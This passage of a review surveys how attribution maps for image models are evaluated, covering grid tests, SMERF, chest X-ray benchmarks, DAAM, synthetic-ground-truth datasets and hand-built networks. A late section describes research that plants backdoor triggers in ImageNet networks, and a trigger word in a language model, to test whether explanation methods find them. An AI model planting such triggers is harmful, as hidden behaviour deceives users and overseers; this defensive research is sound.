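$$L_i=\frac{a_i}{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_{n^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the total positive attribution of the pixels in cell $i$, and $n$ is the number of cells along one side. A map with 6 units of attribution on the boat's cell and a total of 2 on the other three scores 0.75. A map with attribution spread evenly across the four cells scores 0.25.

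Counting the whole cell as correct has an advantage over using drawn outlines. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, that water is in the same cell as the boat, so marking it doesn't lower a faithful map's score.

The game still assumes that nothing in the other cells adds to the score for "boat". To make this more likely, testers use only photographs that the network classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99. Rao, Böhle and Schiele showed in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that the assumption can still fail. In one of their grids, two cells held different kinds of dog, and the features of one dog raised the score for the other. A map that marked both dogs would lose points even though it correctly showed what the network had used.

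### Cells that cannot count

A convolutional network normally processes the whole grid and pools evidence from every cell into one score per class. The DiFull setting changes the network so that each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own final classification step. The score for the boat at the top left then depends only on that photograph, so any credit that a method gives to the other three cells is certainly wrong, and nobody has to judge which parts of the image the network should have used.

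Rao and colleagues also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner. The grid might then contain two boats, only one of which can affect the score. This test identifies methods that highlight anything boat-like, whether or not the network used it.

They first tried this on VGG11 and ResNet18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended it to seven convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and added LRP. They made 2,000 maps per method for each setting and applied every method at several depths, from input pixels to the last convolutional layer.

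The table summarises results for some of the methods. Input × gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient of the score with respect to that value. Integrated gradients averages these gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the score changes, and RISE does something similar with random masks.

| Method | Ordinary grid, at the input | Ordinary grid, at the last layer | DiFull |
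|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, integrated gradients | Close to chance | About as good as GradCAM | Near-perfect at all depths |
| GradCAM | Very poor | Good | Credits the disconnected object of the same class |
| LRP | Strong | Strong | Near-perfect at all depths |
| Occlusion | Weaker | Better | Good, slightly worse at later layers |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

GradCAM fails in DiFull because it averages gradients over all positions. Suppose that each of the four cells is a single position, and that one channel of the network responds with a value of 5 to two boats, one at the top left and one in a disconnected cell. The gradient, which measures how strongly the score reacts to that channel, is 0.4 at the top left and 0 in the disconnected cells. GradCAM multiplies every activation by the average gradient, 0.4/4 = 0.1, so both boats get 0.5. Multiplying position by position would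 give 2 to the boat at the top left and 0 to the other. Layer-CAM, a relative of GradCAM, avoids this problem by skipping the averaging.

This fault is invisible in a photograph with one boat, and would also be invisible in an ordinary grid with four different classes, where GradCAM at the last layer did well.

Rankings of explanation methods can be misleading when the methods explain the network from different depths. GradCAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short step from there to the score. Integrated gradients usually goes back to the pixels, which is much harder. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the last layer, the difference between them almost disappeared.

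Blurring also closed much of the gap. Rao and colleagues smoothed the pixel-level maps of integrated gradients with a kernel 257 pixels wide, and on VGG19 the result beat GradCAM at the last layer. But the grids were 448 pixels wide and each cell only 224, so a map blurred that much can show which photograph mattered, but very little about which part of it did. Smoothing also improved input × gradient on VGG19, but not on networks with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values between layers.

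LRP scored well but has a similar weakness. Its scores came from one choice of propagation rules, and its performance was highly sensitive to a parameter that sets how much extra weight positive contributions get. Rao and colleagues add that someone could build a network with exactly the same outputs in which LRP assigns relevance to disconnected cells.

Passing DiFull is weaker evidence than failing it. The gradient for a disconnected cell is exactly zero, so a method that multiplies by the gradient at each position is almost certain to pass. This is how input × gradient could be near-perfect in DiFull and close to chance on the ordinary grid. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't check how a method distributes credit inside the right cell, because the correct distribution is unknown.

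### Whether a grid is a scene

A tiled grid has competition between queries but few of the other features listed above. Its objects never overlap or touch, and each photograph gets the same area. Counting applies only to DiFull's repeated class, and relations such as "left of" reflect only the arbitrary placement of the photographs. The network also never saw such grids in training. DiFull separates the photographs further by removing every path through which one could affect the result for another.

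So a grid is a good test of pointing, and DiFull adds a partial test of use. Neither tests combination, since there is nothing to combine. Rao and colleagues tried a compromise, DiPart, which keeps the separate classification steps but lets pixels near a border influence the neighbouring cell. Its results were similar to DiFull's.

These experiments date from a time when most attribution methods explained convolutional classifiers with fixed class lists. Later tests moved to image-text encoders and diffusion models, and from tiles to real photographs. Helbling and colleagues used a multi-class split of PASCAL VOC in 2025, and Bilgiç and colleagues reported scores on COCO and a user study with two-object photographs in 2026. Objects in these photographs overlap and differ in size naturally. But the ground truth is still an object's outline or name, so the newer scores also measure how well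 an explanation points to an object.

### Sanity Simulations: rules that the experimenter chose

To test use and combination, the tester has to know how the model combines objects. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) present a framework called SMERF, in which they trained small networks on rules they had chosen, so they knew how the networks combined objects.

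Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains up to three white shapes at random places on a black background: the letter A or B, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels, and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues generated thousands of images of each combination and labelled them 0 or 1 according to one of seven rules.

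| Condition | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Simple-FR | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple-NR | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Complex-FR | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex-CR1 | With the small box: 1 if the large box is there too, otherwise 0. Without it: the letter decides |
| Complex-CR2 | With the large box: 1 if the small box is there too, otherwise 0. Without it: the letter decides |
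| Complex-CR3 | With the small box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex-CR4 | With the large box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 |

The abbreviations come from a story in which the network has to recognise the letter and the boxes are misleading context. NR (no reliance) means the network does not rely on the context, FR (full reliance) means it relies on it entirely, and CR (conditional reliance) means it relies on it under some conditions.

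A label rule is a ground truth for the explanation only if the network learned that rule. Kim and colleagues therefore tested each network on new images of every combination. Because these images can differ in a single shape, they could also check which shapes changed the prediction. Accuracy was 100% on every combination for the two simple rules and at least 96.8% for Complex-FR, but it fell to 90% on the worst combination for the conditional rules. Kim and colleagues call this accuracy near-perfect, but where it was 90%, the network sometimes did not follow the rule, and a map that showed this faithfully would have scored lower.

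IoU was a poor measure here. In an example from the paper, a map gives every pixel of a relevant shape the value 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant shape 0.8. The tester keeps only the 247 highest-valued pixels, because the relevant shape contains 247 pixels. All of them lie on that shape, so the IoU is 1, and the large amount of credit on the irrelevant shape does not lower the score.

Kim and colleagues mainly used shares of the total attribution instead. In the same example, the relevant shape gets a share of 0.75 and the irrelevant one 0.24. They counted a method as succeeding on a combination if the relevant shapes got more than half of the attribution, and as failing if the irrelevant shapes got more than the relevant ones.

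### How the methods did

Kim and colleagues tested ten methods, some in several versions. Under the simple rules, most methods put more than half of their attribution on the right shape on average. The exceptions were plain gradients, smoothed gradients, and the older methods DeConvNet and guided backpropagation. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, succeeded on every combination under both simple rules.

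Even there, as more shapes appeared in the image, the relevant shape's share fell and the irrelevant shapes' share rose. The rule was the same and the network still followed it perfectly, so the explanation methods caused the decline. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that extra objects by themselves make maps worse.

The complex rules lowered the relevant share for every method. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached one half on average, while GradCAM and DeepSHAP (another method that compares an image with reference inputs) dropped further. Every method's average IoU was below 0.5. Only a version of LRP succeeded on all combinations under a complex rule, and it did so only on Complex-FR.

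In the worst case under Complex-CR2, the image contains the letter B and the large box but no small box. The large box stops the letter from influencing the network's answer, so the answer is 0. Yet most methods gave the letter more credit than the box. This combination had the lowest score for 13 of the 15 versions tested.

Network size is unlikely to explain the drop in scores. Kim and colleagues used a larger network for the complex rules than for the simple ones, but they saw the same drop when they repeated the experiments with AlexNet and VGG16, two standard networks. The drop also remained in networks trained to resist adversarial changes to the image. Scores fell further when they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The worst-case share was then far below one half for every method, even under the simple rules.

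### Whether maps reveal the rule

Kim and colleagues show maps from integrated gradients, one of the best methods they tested, for four images under all seven rules. Every map highlights nearly every shape. In one image, the large box looks most important even under rules that make it irrelevant there. They conclude that a user could not work out the rule from the maps.

This is their own reading of a few examples, since they didn't ask any users. Finding out how often users go wrong would take a study like the one by Bilgiç and colleagues, but with people guessing the rule instead of the query.

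But the problem would remain even if the maps were perfect. When both boxes are present, the correct map in SMERF highlights both under Complex-FR, Complex-CR1 and Complex-CR2, so three different rules share the same ideal map. Under Complex-CR2, an image with only the large box also gets a 0 because the small box is missing, and a map cannot mark a missing box. A user could tell the rules apart only by comparing maps, or preferably predictions, across images with different combinations of shapes.

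Low scores in SMERF therefore mean that the methods often failed to mark the shapes the model used to determine its answer. A single map also doesn't show how the model combined those shapes, and a better attribution method wouldn't change that.

### Chest X-rays with several findings

A chest X-ray can naturally have several labels, since one patient can have an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a catheter, and these may overlap. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven methods, including GradCAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, with human readers on such images.

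The researchers trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 X-rays, and tested them on 668 others in which two radiologists had outlined ten kinds of finding. Because experts disagree about where a finding ends, three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the first two serves as a human benchmark. Even for an enlarged heart, the easiest case, the human mIoU was 0.72.

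GradCAM on a network called DenseNet121 generally performed best, so the researchers compared this combination with the human readers. On average, its mIoU was 24% lower than theirs, and its hit rate, the measure used in the pointing game, was 29% lower. The results varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, the mIoU was 76% below the human benchmark, while for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it was more than twice the human figure. GradCAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the readers' for any finding.

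The network could make good predictions even when its maps were poor. For support devices such as catheters and pacemakers, it ranked a random X-ray with a device above a random X-ray without one about 97% of the time. GradCAM's mIoU for these devices was 0.16, and the highest point of its map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Size and shape explain part of this. IoU rose by about 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding. It fell by 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated examples, and by 0.26 from those that best filled a rectangle around them to those that filled it least. The researchers estimated each effect separately, so the figures may partly measure the same thing, since a catheter is both thin and small. They suspect that coarse maps are the cause. GradCAM's map had 14 by 14 cells for an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 140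 pixels across, large enough to contain a small lesion.

The number of separate patches of a finding had no clear effect on GradCAM's scores. But on inspection, the maps often merged several patches into one large area, so they would be of little use for counting them.

The maps also overlapped better with the outlines when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 over all findings. Part of this correlation arises because the researchers emptied the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a threshold. When they used the hit rate instead, and only X-rays that had the finding, confidence was positively correlated with success for four of the ten findings.

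The researchers acknowledge that their study can't establish whether GradCAM highlights the regions the network used. Poor overlap with the lesion could occur because GradCAM failed to highlight a lesion the network used, or because the network relied on another region that GradCAM correctly highlighted. SMERF avoids this ambiguity by using known rules, but its images contain boxes and letters instead of lungs.

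### Two similar nouns in a prompt

An image generator creates the scene itself and can leave out one of the requested objects. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this in Stable Diffusion 2.0 with their method, DAAM.

The researchers generated 1,000 images from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". In about half the prompts, the two nouns were cohyponyms, words that fall under the same broader term, as giraffe and zebra do. The others paired unlike things, such as a cake and a bus. Three people then looked at each image and marked which of 28 listed objects they could see.

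Both objects appeared in 61% of the images for unlike nouns and 52% for similar ones. The difference was much larger for the overlap between the two nouns' maps, with an average IoU of 0.229 for unlike nouns and 0.467 for similar ones. Images with more overlap were also less often correct. When the IoU was at most 0.4, between 72% and 78% of the images were correct, depending on whether the nouns were similar. When it was 0.6 or more, between 10% and 36% were correct.

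Tang and colleagues take this as a sign of entanglement, meaning that the model mixes up the two objects. The overlap may instead result from the failure. The absent-word control showed that DAAM's map for a missing object tends to outline whatever is there instead. If the model draws only a giraffe, the map for "zebra" will probably land on the giraffe. High overlap is then a useful warning that an object is missing, but it doesn't explain why the model left it out. To find out, one would have to separate the two maps during generation and see whether the zebra appears.

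### Adjectives that spread

Adjectives test binding more directly. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", "rusty" describes the shovel. Tang and colleagues generated images for 1,000 ordinary captions and compared the map of each adjective with that of its noun. On average, 78% of the noun's map lay inside the adjective's map, but only 62% of the adjective's map lay inside the noun's, with the other 38% falling on other parts of the picture.

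They then changed the adjective to see whether the spread affected the images. The shed didn't look clean with "rusty", turned grey with "metallic" and became wooden with "wooden". In the second prompt, about a ball rolling down a hill, "bumpy" roughened the ground and "spiky" produced blades of grass. In the third, about a blue, green or red car, the car's color tinted the street.

Changing a word and observing how the picture changes provides evidence of use, which the maps alone can't. But to keep the layout the same, Tang and colleagues fixed the cross-attention maps to those of the first prompt. "Metallic" was therefore given the broad map of "rusty", and the model mixed it into the shed wherever "rusty" had been. The experiment supports the claim that broad attention to an adjective changes the background. It doesn't show whether "metallic" would have spread as far with its own map,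 and three prompts are too few to tell how often this happens. Tang and colleagues note that users may want some spreading, since rusty shovels tend to be found in rusty places.

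## Synthetic images and the ground truth they offer

The chest X-ray study could not determine whether GradCAM or the network was at fault, because nobody knows which pixels a network uses in a real X-ray. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) imagine a dataset in which every X-ray showing a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on it would learn to rely on the cross, as the boat classifier relied on water.

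The main attraction of synthetic images is that the experimenter who draws them knows what they contain. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label from the features that influence the model's prediction. Making the dataset directly provides ground truth only for the first. A test of faithfulness needs the second, so the experimenter has to justify inferring it from the first.

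### How the images are made

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses 10,000 rendered images, each showing three to ten simple solids, such as cubes and spheres, on a plain grey surface. The model receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The software that placed the sphere can also produce its exact mask. A question about another object changes the mask but not the image, so an explanation map that ignores the question can't do well.

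CLEVR-XAI has 39,761 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones, which involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that a complex question has no single right mask. In one of their examples, the question refers first to a small brown sphere and then to the other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere, a wider one adds the other small objects, including a cube, and a third adds every shiny object the model might have to consider before answering. A map that marks the cube is therefore partly wrong under the first mask but right under the second.

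One of their main measures is the share of a map's attribution that falls inside the mask, similar to what Kim and colleagues used for their letters and boxes. They avoid IoU because a model may need only part of an object. They also tried several variants of each explanation method and ten ways of merging a map's colour channels, and reported the best result. This overstates how well the methods would work in practice, since someone explaining a new model has no masks to tune against.

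BAM (Yang and Kim, 2019) pastes objects from MS COCO onto photographs of places. Each image has one label for the object and another for the scene, so a faithful map should highlight different regions for a network trained on object labels and one trained on scene labels. The experimenter can also pair an object with one kind of background more often than with others, which can lead the network to rely on the background. However, the images look artificial. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) point out that a dog placed in a bamboo forest might confuse participants in a user study.

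FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset of rendered birds in 50 classes, each with a particular combination of parts, such as a beak, wings, feet and a tail. The experimenter can render the same bird without its beak and measure how far the network's score drops. In tests that replace part of a photograph, the usual worry is that the score drops because the edited image is unlike the training images. FunnyBirds removes this worry by including birds with missing parts in the training images.

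Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They varied the color, size, rotation and position of the shapes at random, and took the backgrounds for all six classes from the same pool. Some shapes are very small, which makes them hard for methods that produce coarse maps.

They used these images to judge the measures that researchers apply to photographs, which have no ground truth. They made maps with ten attribution methods for four networks and checked which measures agreed best with the true masks. Average Drop, a widely used measure, agreed least. It hides everything outside the highlighted area and records how much confidence the network loses, so a map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score. Their own measure, ARCC, agreed best, but it rewards small maps, which may have helped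 it on a dataset with very small shapes. On FunnyBirds, ARCC did about as well as ROAD, an existing measure.

### From the label to the map

To use a mask from one of these datasets as the right answer for an explanation, one has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The label depends only on a region R of the image.
2. The model predicts the label accurately on new images.
3. A model that does so must be using R and nothing else.
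4. A faithful map marks what the model uses, so it marks R.

Domeniconi and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that their networks rely on the shape, because the backgrounds in their images don't predict the class and the networks reach around 99% accuracy on new images.

A mask can leave out pixels that help to determine the label. To distinguish an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to use the pixels in the middle, where the drawing behind an empty circle is visible. If the mask covers only the circle's outline, those pixels count as background. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) deals with a similar problem in images that contain either a T-shaped block near the top left or an L-shaped block near the bottom right. A network can recognise the T by the absence of the L, so every mask includes both places.

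The second premise is easy to check, though researchers use different thresholds. Clark and colleagues accept networks with a test accuracy of 80%, so a network they accept could often depart from the rule.

The third premise is the weak one. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) state it explicitly in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*. They computed each image's label from the number of shapes of each kind, giving each kind a weight, and argued that a network that estimates this function correctly must also have learned the weights.

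One of their own rules is a counterexample. It labels an image 1 if

$$n_1-0.5\,n_2\ge 0$$

and 0 otherwise, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of, say, circles and squares. In their shape dataset, an image contains at most two shapes of each kind. The label is therefore 0 only if there are no circles and at least one square. If the weight of the squares were 0.1 instead of 0.5, every label would stay the same. A network could be right about every image without having learned the weight of 0.5, so its accuracy can't show that 0.5 is the right importance for a square. (Their other rules produce a number instead of a class, and there a change in the weights does change the target.)

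They also compared their ground truth with maps from LIME, a method that covers parts of an image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. They chose LIME because other researchers had used and tested it widely. But if the ground truth relies on LIME for validation, it can't serve as an independent test of LIME.

### Two cues for the same label

The third premise fails most clearly when two cues both predict the label. Suppose that a dataset contains circles on stripes and squares on dots, and no other combination. Let $S$ be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let $B$ be 1 for stripes and −1 for dots. A network computes the score

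$$f=aS+bB$$

and answers "circle" if $f$ is positive. Here are three networks with different weights:

| Network | $a$ | $b$ | Score for a circle on stripes | Score for a circle on dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses mostly the background | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Uses only the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All three networks are 100% accurate on the dataset and on any new images made in the same way. If the tester takes the shape as the ground truth, a faithful map of the second network gets a share of 0.2, while a method that ignored the network and outlined the foreground would get 1. The last column distinguishes the networks only because it uses an image that isn't in the dataset.

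*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that resembles this case. Its dataset consists of shapes and pictures of dinosaurs placed on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every object appears equally often on every background. In the imbalanced version, some objects appear more often on particular backgrounds. The table shows the ranges for three attribution methods applied to a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

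| Network and dataset | Attribution inside the object | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, balanced | 94–96% | 86% |
| Convolutional, imbalanced | 50–53% | 93% |
| Transformer, balanced | 68–71% | 82% |
| Transformer, imbalanced | 49–58% | 96% |

The networks trained on the imbalanced images were more accurate but, judging by the maps, relied less on the object. A tester who used accuracy to check that a network had learned the object would therefore have trusted the wrong networks most. The evidence that the networks relied on the background is indirect, because much of it comes from the maps themselves. Moving each object to a different background and recording the change in the score would test that reliance without using any explanation method.

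The transformer's 68–71% on balanced images is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer actually uses the background, since it can attend to any patch of the image from the start. If they are right, the maps are accurate and the mask is the wrong ground truth for this network.

Two cues can also lie on the same pixels. Schuessler and colleagues rendered two kinds of abstract animal that differ in the position of their arms. They made color and rotation predict the kind as well, and let the arm positions of the two kinds overlap slightly so a classifier would have a reason to use these other cues. A map that marks the arms doesn't show whether the classifier used their position or their color.

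In this case, looking at the classifier's predictions was more informative. Schuessler and colleagues showed thirty people a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score, without attribution maps. Of them, 83% recognized that the classifier used the arm position, 43% noticed the color and 47% the rotation.

### Suppressor variables

A network can also benefit from inputs that have no statistical association with the label. Clark and colleagues study these inputs, called suppressor variables, which help a model remove noise from other inputs. In a photograph, for example, parts of the background can show how bright the lighting is, and a network can use them to correct the brightness of the object.

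For example, let $s$ be 1 for a bright object and −1 for a dark one, and let $l$ be the lighting, which is independent of the object. A pixel on the object has the value $x_1=s+l$, and a pixel on the background has the value $x_2=l$. A bright object in dim light, with $l=-2$, gives $x_1=-1$. A dark object in normal light, with $l=0$, also gives $x_1=-1$, so the object's pixel alone can't distinguish them. A network that computes $x_1-x_2$ is always right, because the difference equals $s$.

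On its own, the background pixel carries no information about the label. But changing it from −2 to 0 in the first image moves the score from 1 to −1, and the network gives the wrong answer. A faithful map therefore has to mark the background, even though the label depends only on the object and the network is perfectly accurate.

Clark and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They count an input as important only if it is associated with the label, statistically or by construction, so they treat attribution to a suppressor as a false positive. They reason that people often expect an explanation to identify features that are truly related to what the model predicts. A doctor who wants to know which tissue indicates a disease has little use for a pixel that only reveals the brightness of the scan. This is a sensible question about the data, but an engineer who wants to know when the network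 will fail needs to know about the background pixel.

Clark and colleagues' benchmark adds suppressors in a controlled way. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In one version, every background pixel is independent noise, while in another they smooth the noise, so that the pixels around a block carry information about the noise on it. They compared sixteen explanation methods with four images made without using the network: the outputs of two edge detectors, an image of random values, and the input image with its negative values set to zero.

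Most methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. When the blocks could appear anywhere in any orientation, one of the edge detectors beat nearly all the methods on smoothed backgrounds. Clark and colleagues advise some caution about this result because the blocks stood out strongly in those images and so were easy for an edge detector to find.

The methods may have scored lower on smoothed noise because they attributed importance to background pixels that the network ignored, or because the network used those pixels to cancel noise and the methods reported this correctly. The masks are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Clark and colleagues also found that networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps, which may be another sign that the networks solved the task in different ways.

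### Making every other cue uninformative

One way to address the two-cue problem is to remove the second cue. CLEVR-XAI has the same grey surface in every scene, the balanced images in XAI-Units pair every object with every background, and Domeniconi and colleagues use one pool of drawings for all classes. With six equally common classes, a network that used only such a background would be right one time in six, so a network with 99% accuracy must be using the shape.

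Perfect accuracy doesn't show that the network uses only the shape. Suppose circles and squares appear equally often on both backgrounds, and the score $f=aS+bB$ from above has $a=0.6$ and $b=0.4$. A circle then gets 1 on stripes and 0.2 on dots, while a square gets −0.2 on stripes and −1 on dots. Every answer is correct, yet the background supplies 40% of the weight. Training normally works against this, because the background lowers the network's confidence in half of the images. That is a reason to expect a small $b$, but accuracy alone can't confirm it.

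Suppressors also remain, and training favours keeping them because they help the network make predictions. Even without varied lighting, a network finds the edge of a shape by comparing the pixels on either side of it, and one side lies outside the mask. In CLEVR-XAI, the shadows that objects cast on the grey surface also contain information about the objects' shapes. Arras and colleagues noticed that a network might similarly recognise an object by the empty space around it, but they argue that placing objects close together, with some partly hidden, largely prevents this.

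For these reasons, a map that extends slightly past the object is only weak evidence against a method, while a map that puts most of its attribution on an unrelated object or a distant part of a plain surface is much stronger evidence. Tests on such images are therefore better at detecting large errors than at ranking methods with close scores.

The size of the mask also matters. Domeniconi and colleagues compared maps with masks by cosine similarity. Suppose a filled square covers 100 pixels and the network recognises it by 25 of them along the edges. A map that marks exactly those 25 pixels equally has a cosine similarity of

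$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{25}\sqrt{100}}=0.5$$

to the full square, although it is perfectly faithful. The share of attribution inside the mask avoids this penalty, since all of the map lies on the square.

### Building the model by hand

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues set the weights of small networks by hand so that each one shows a known behaviour, whereas a trained network might not learn the intended rule. One network returns a weighted sum of its inputs. In another, one input can cancel the effect of a second, much as a normal temperature is less informative when a patient has just taken a drug against fever. Others compute logical AND or OR.

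This answers the objection to the third premise, because nobody has to infer what the network learned. A method could still score low for another reason, since knowing every weight doesn't determine how to divide credit among the inputs. When either of two inputs would be enough to produce the output, reasonable definitions of importance can give each one half the credit or none. Lee and colleagues derive the ground-truth scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0, so a method that defines importance differently can lose points without being wrong about the network.

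The wiring of a network also affects the scores. Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. On the task with cancelling inputs, integrated gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained ones. They think the error is higher on the hand-built network because it cancels the inputs inside single units, where the gradient becomes zero and the method misses both inputs. A trained network probably spreads the cancelling over many units. If so, a method can fail on a hand-built network because of a design that trained networks rarely have.

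For image models, the larger limitation of XAI-Units is that its hand-built networks only handle tables of numbers. The networks for its image datasets are trained, so the masks for those datasets again depend on the third premise. Setting weights by hand is practical for a simple rule with ten inputs, but nobody knows how to do it for a network that recognises dogs.

### Planting a trigger

A third option is to train a realistic network and add one piece of behaviour to it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers, also called trojans or backdoors, in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For one trigger, they pasted a smiley emoji onto a few training images and relabelled those images "bullfrog". After two more passes over the training data, the network classified 95.8% of new images containing the emoji as "bullfrog",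 whatever else they showed. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

There are twelve triggers of three types:

| Type | Example | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin, "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the photograph | Fork, "cicada" | 31–43% |

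The success rate is better evidence than accuracy on the original task, because the same photograph with and without the emoji forms a counterfactual pair. The change in the label shows that the emoji affects the network. The evidence is much weaker for the natural objects. The network labelled only 30.8% of the images containing a fork as "cicada", so the fork didn't determine the answer in most of them.

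Casper and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods from the Captum software library on a ResNet50 and a VGG19 with planted triggers. They gave each method an image containing a trigger patch and measured how strongly the resulting map correlated with the area the patch covered. Most of the methods struggled to beat a trivial baseline, an edge detector that finds outlines in the image without using the network.

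This result is poor even though the test conditions were favourable. The tester already had an image containing the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown fault would not have. The patches were large, 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or about 8% of its area. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly. If a map of such an image is no more informative than the image's outlines, it would hardly help anyone discover the trigger.

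However, comparing a map with the full area of the patch is too strict. The network may recognize the emoji by its eyes or its yellow color, and a map that marked only the eyes would correlate weakly with the whole patch. Half of the patch triggers also work on only one class of image. For example, Casper and colleagues trained the network to label a picture of a red wolf "goose" when it contains a strawberry, but to ignore the strawberry in pictures of other classes. The network needs both the strawberry and the wolf, so a faithful map should mark some of the wolf, too. These problems could lower the scores of good methods, but they don't explain why an edge detector, scored the same way, did about as well.

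Casper and colleagues also tested methods that generate patterns to push the network towards a chosen class, without needing an image that contains the trigger. They consider these methods more useful for finding triggers, but see much room for improvement. They describe rediscovering triggers as one source of evidence about a method, but not a sufficient test.

XAI-Units includes a test with a trigger word planted in a language model, and the result depends heavily on how reliably the model responds to that word. When the model responded reliably, removing words one at a time identified the trigger with a perfect score of 1.000. The score was 0.078 for a version of the model that responded less reliably.

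### Measuring the model's reliance directly

The framework that Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti published in 2026 takes its ground truth from the model's behaviour. It builds on FunnyBirds and defines the importance of a part $S_j$ as the drop in the model's score when the part is missing:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

If a network's score for a bird is 0.9 with its beak and 0.3 without it, the beak has an importance of 0.6. This would hold even if the beak were irrelevant to the true label, so the argument no longer needs the second and third premises. The framework's image network had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of only 0.89, but an explanation can still be right or wrong about a network that makes mistakes.

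The formula comes from the FunnyBirds paper. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended it to black-and-white images, time series and tables of numbers. To make the images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black and dropped three of the 50 classes, because some birds had differed only in color. They then compared the maps from six attribution methods with the measured importance. The similarity score measures how closely the distribution of attribution in a map matches the true one. The AUC measures how well the map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a random map scores 0.5.

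| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME, which the 2023 work on shapes used to check its ground truth, ranks last by similarity and first by AUC. LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which easily separates a white bird from a black background. They get a high AUC for finding the bird, but their low similarity shows that they don't credit the right parts of it. KernelSHAP also used only 25 samples, compared with 1,500 for LIME, so its scores may reflect the settings more than the method.

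The paper criticises BAM for comparing maps across different models instead of scoring a method on one model. It notes that a benchmark made of image mosaics checks where the attribution lies but not how much each region should get. It also points out that methods that compute labels from the number or area of shapes, an approach its first author helped to develop, give a shape the same importance in every image, and that several benchmarks for tables of numbers fix the ground truth without reference to the model.

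Removing one part at a time also fails when either of two parts is enough, as with the classifier that accepts either a dog or a boat. If a network can recognize a bird by its beak or its wings alone, removing just one of them doesn't change the output. Both therefore get an importance of 0, and a map that divides the importance between them is counted as wrong.

The silhouettes add a smaller problem because the framework removes a part by turning its pixels black. Removing an eye in front of the head leaves a black hole in the silhouette, whereas a real bird without an eye would have the same outline and no hole. Part of the eye's measured importance may therefore come from the hole.

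### Refuting a method and confirming one

When the ground truth is secure, a single synthetic test can show that a method is wrong. One of the hand-built networks in XAI-Units has inputs that add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these inputs no credit, but Captum's version gave them a lot, with an error of 62.9 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Lee and colleagues traced the fault to a normalisation step that the software applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error down to 0. The test is valid whether or not the artificial network resembles a real one, because a program that gets this case wrong doesn't do what its designers intended.

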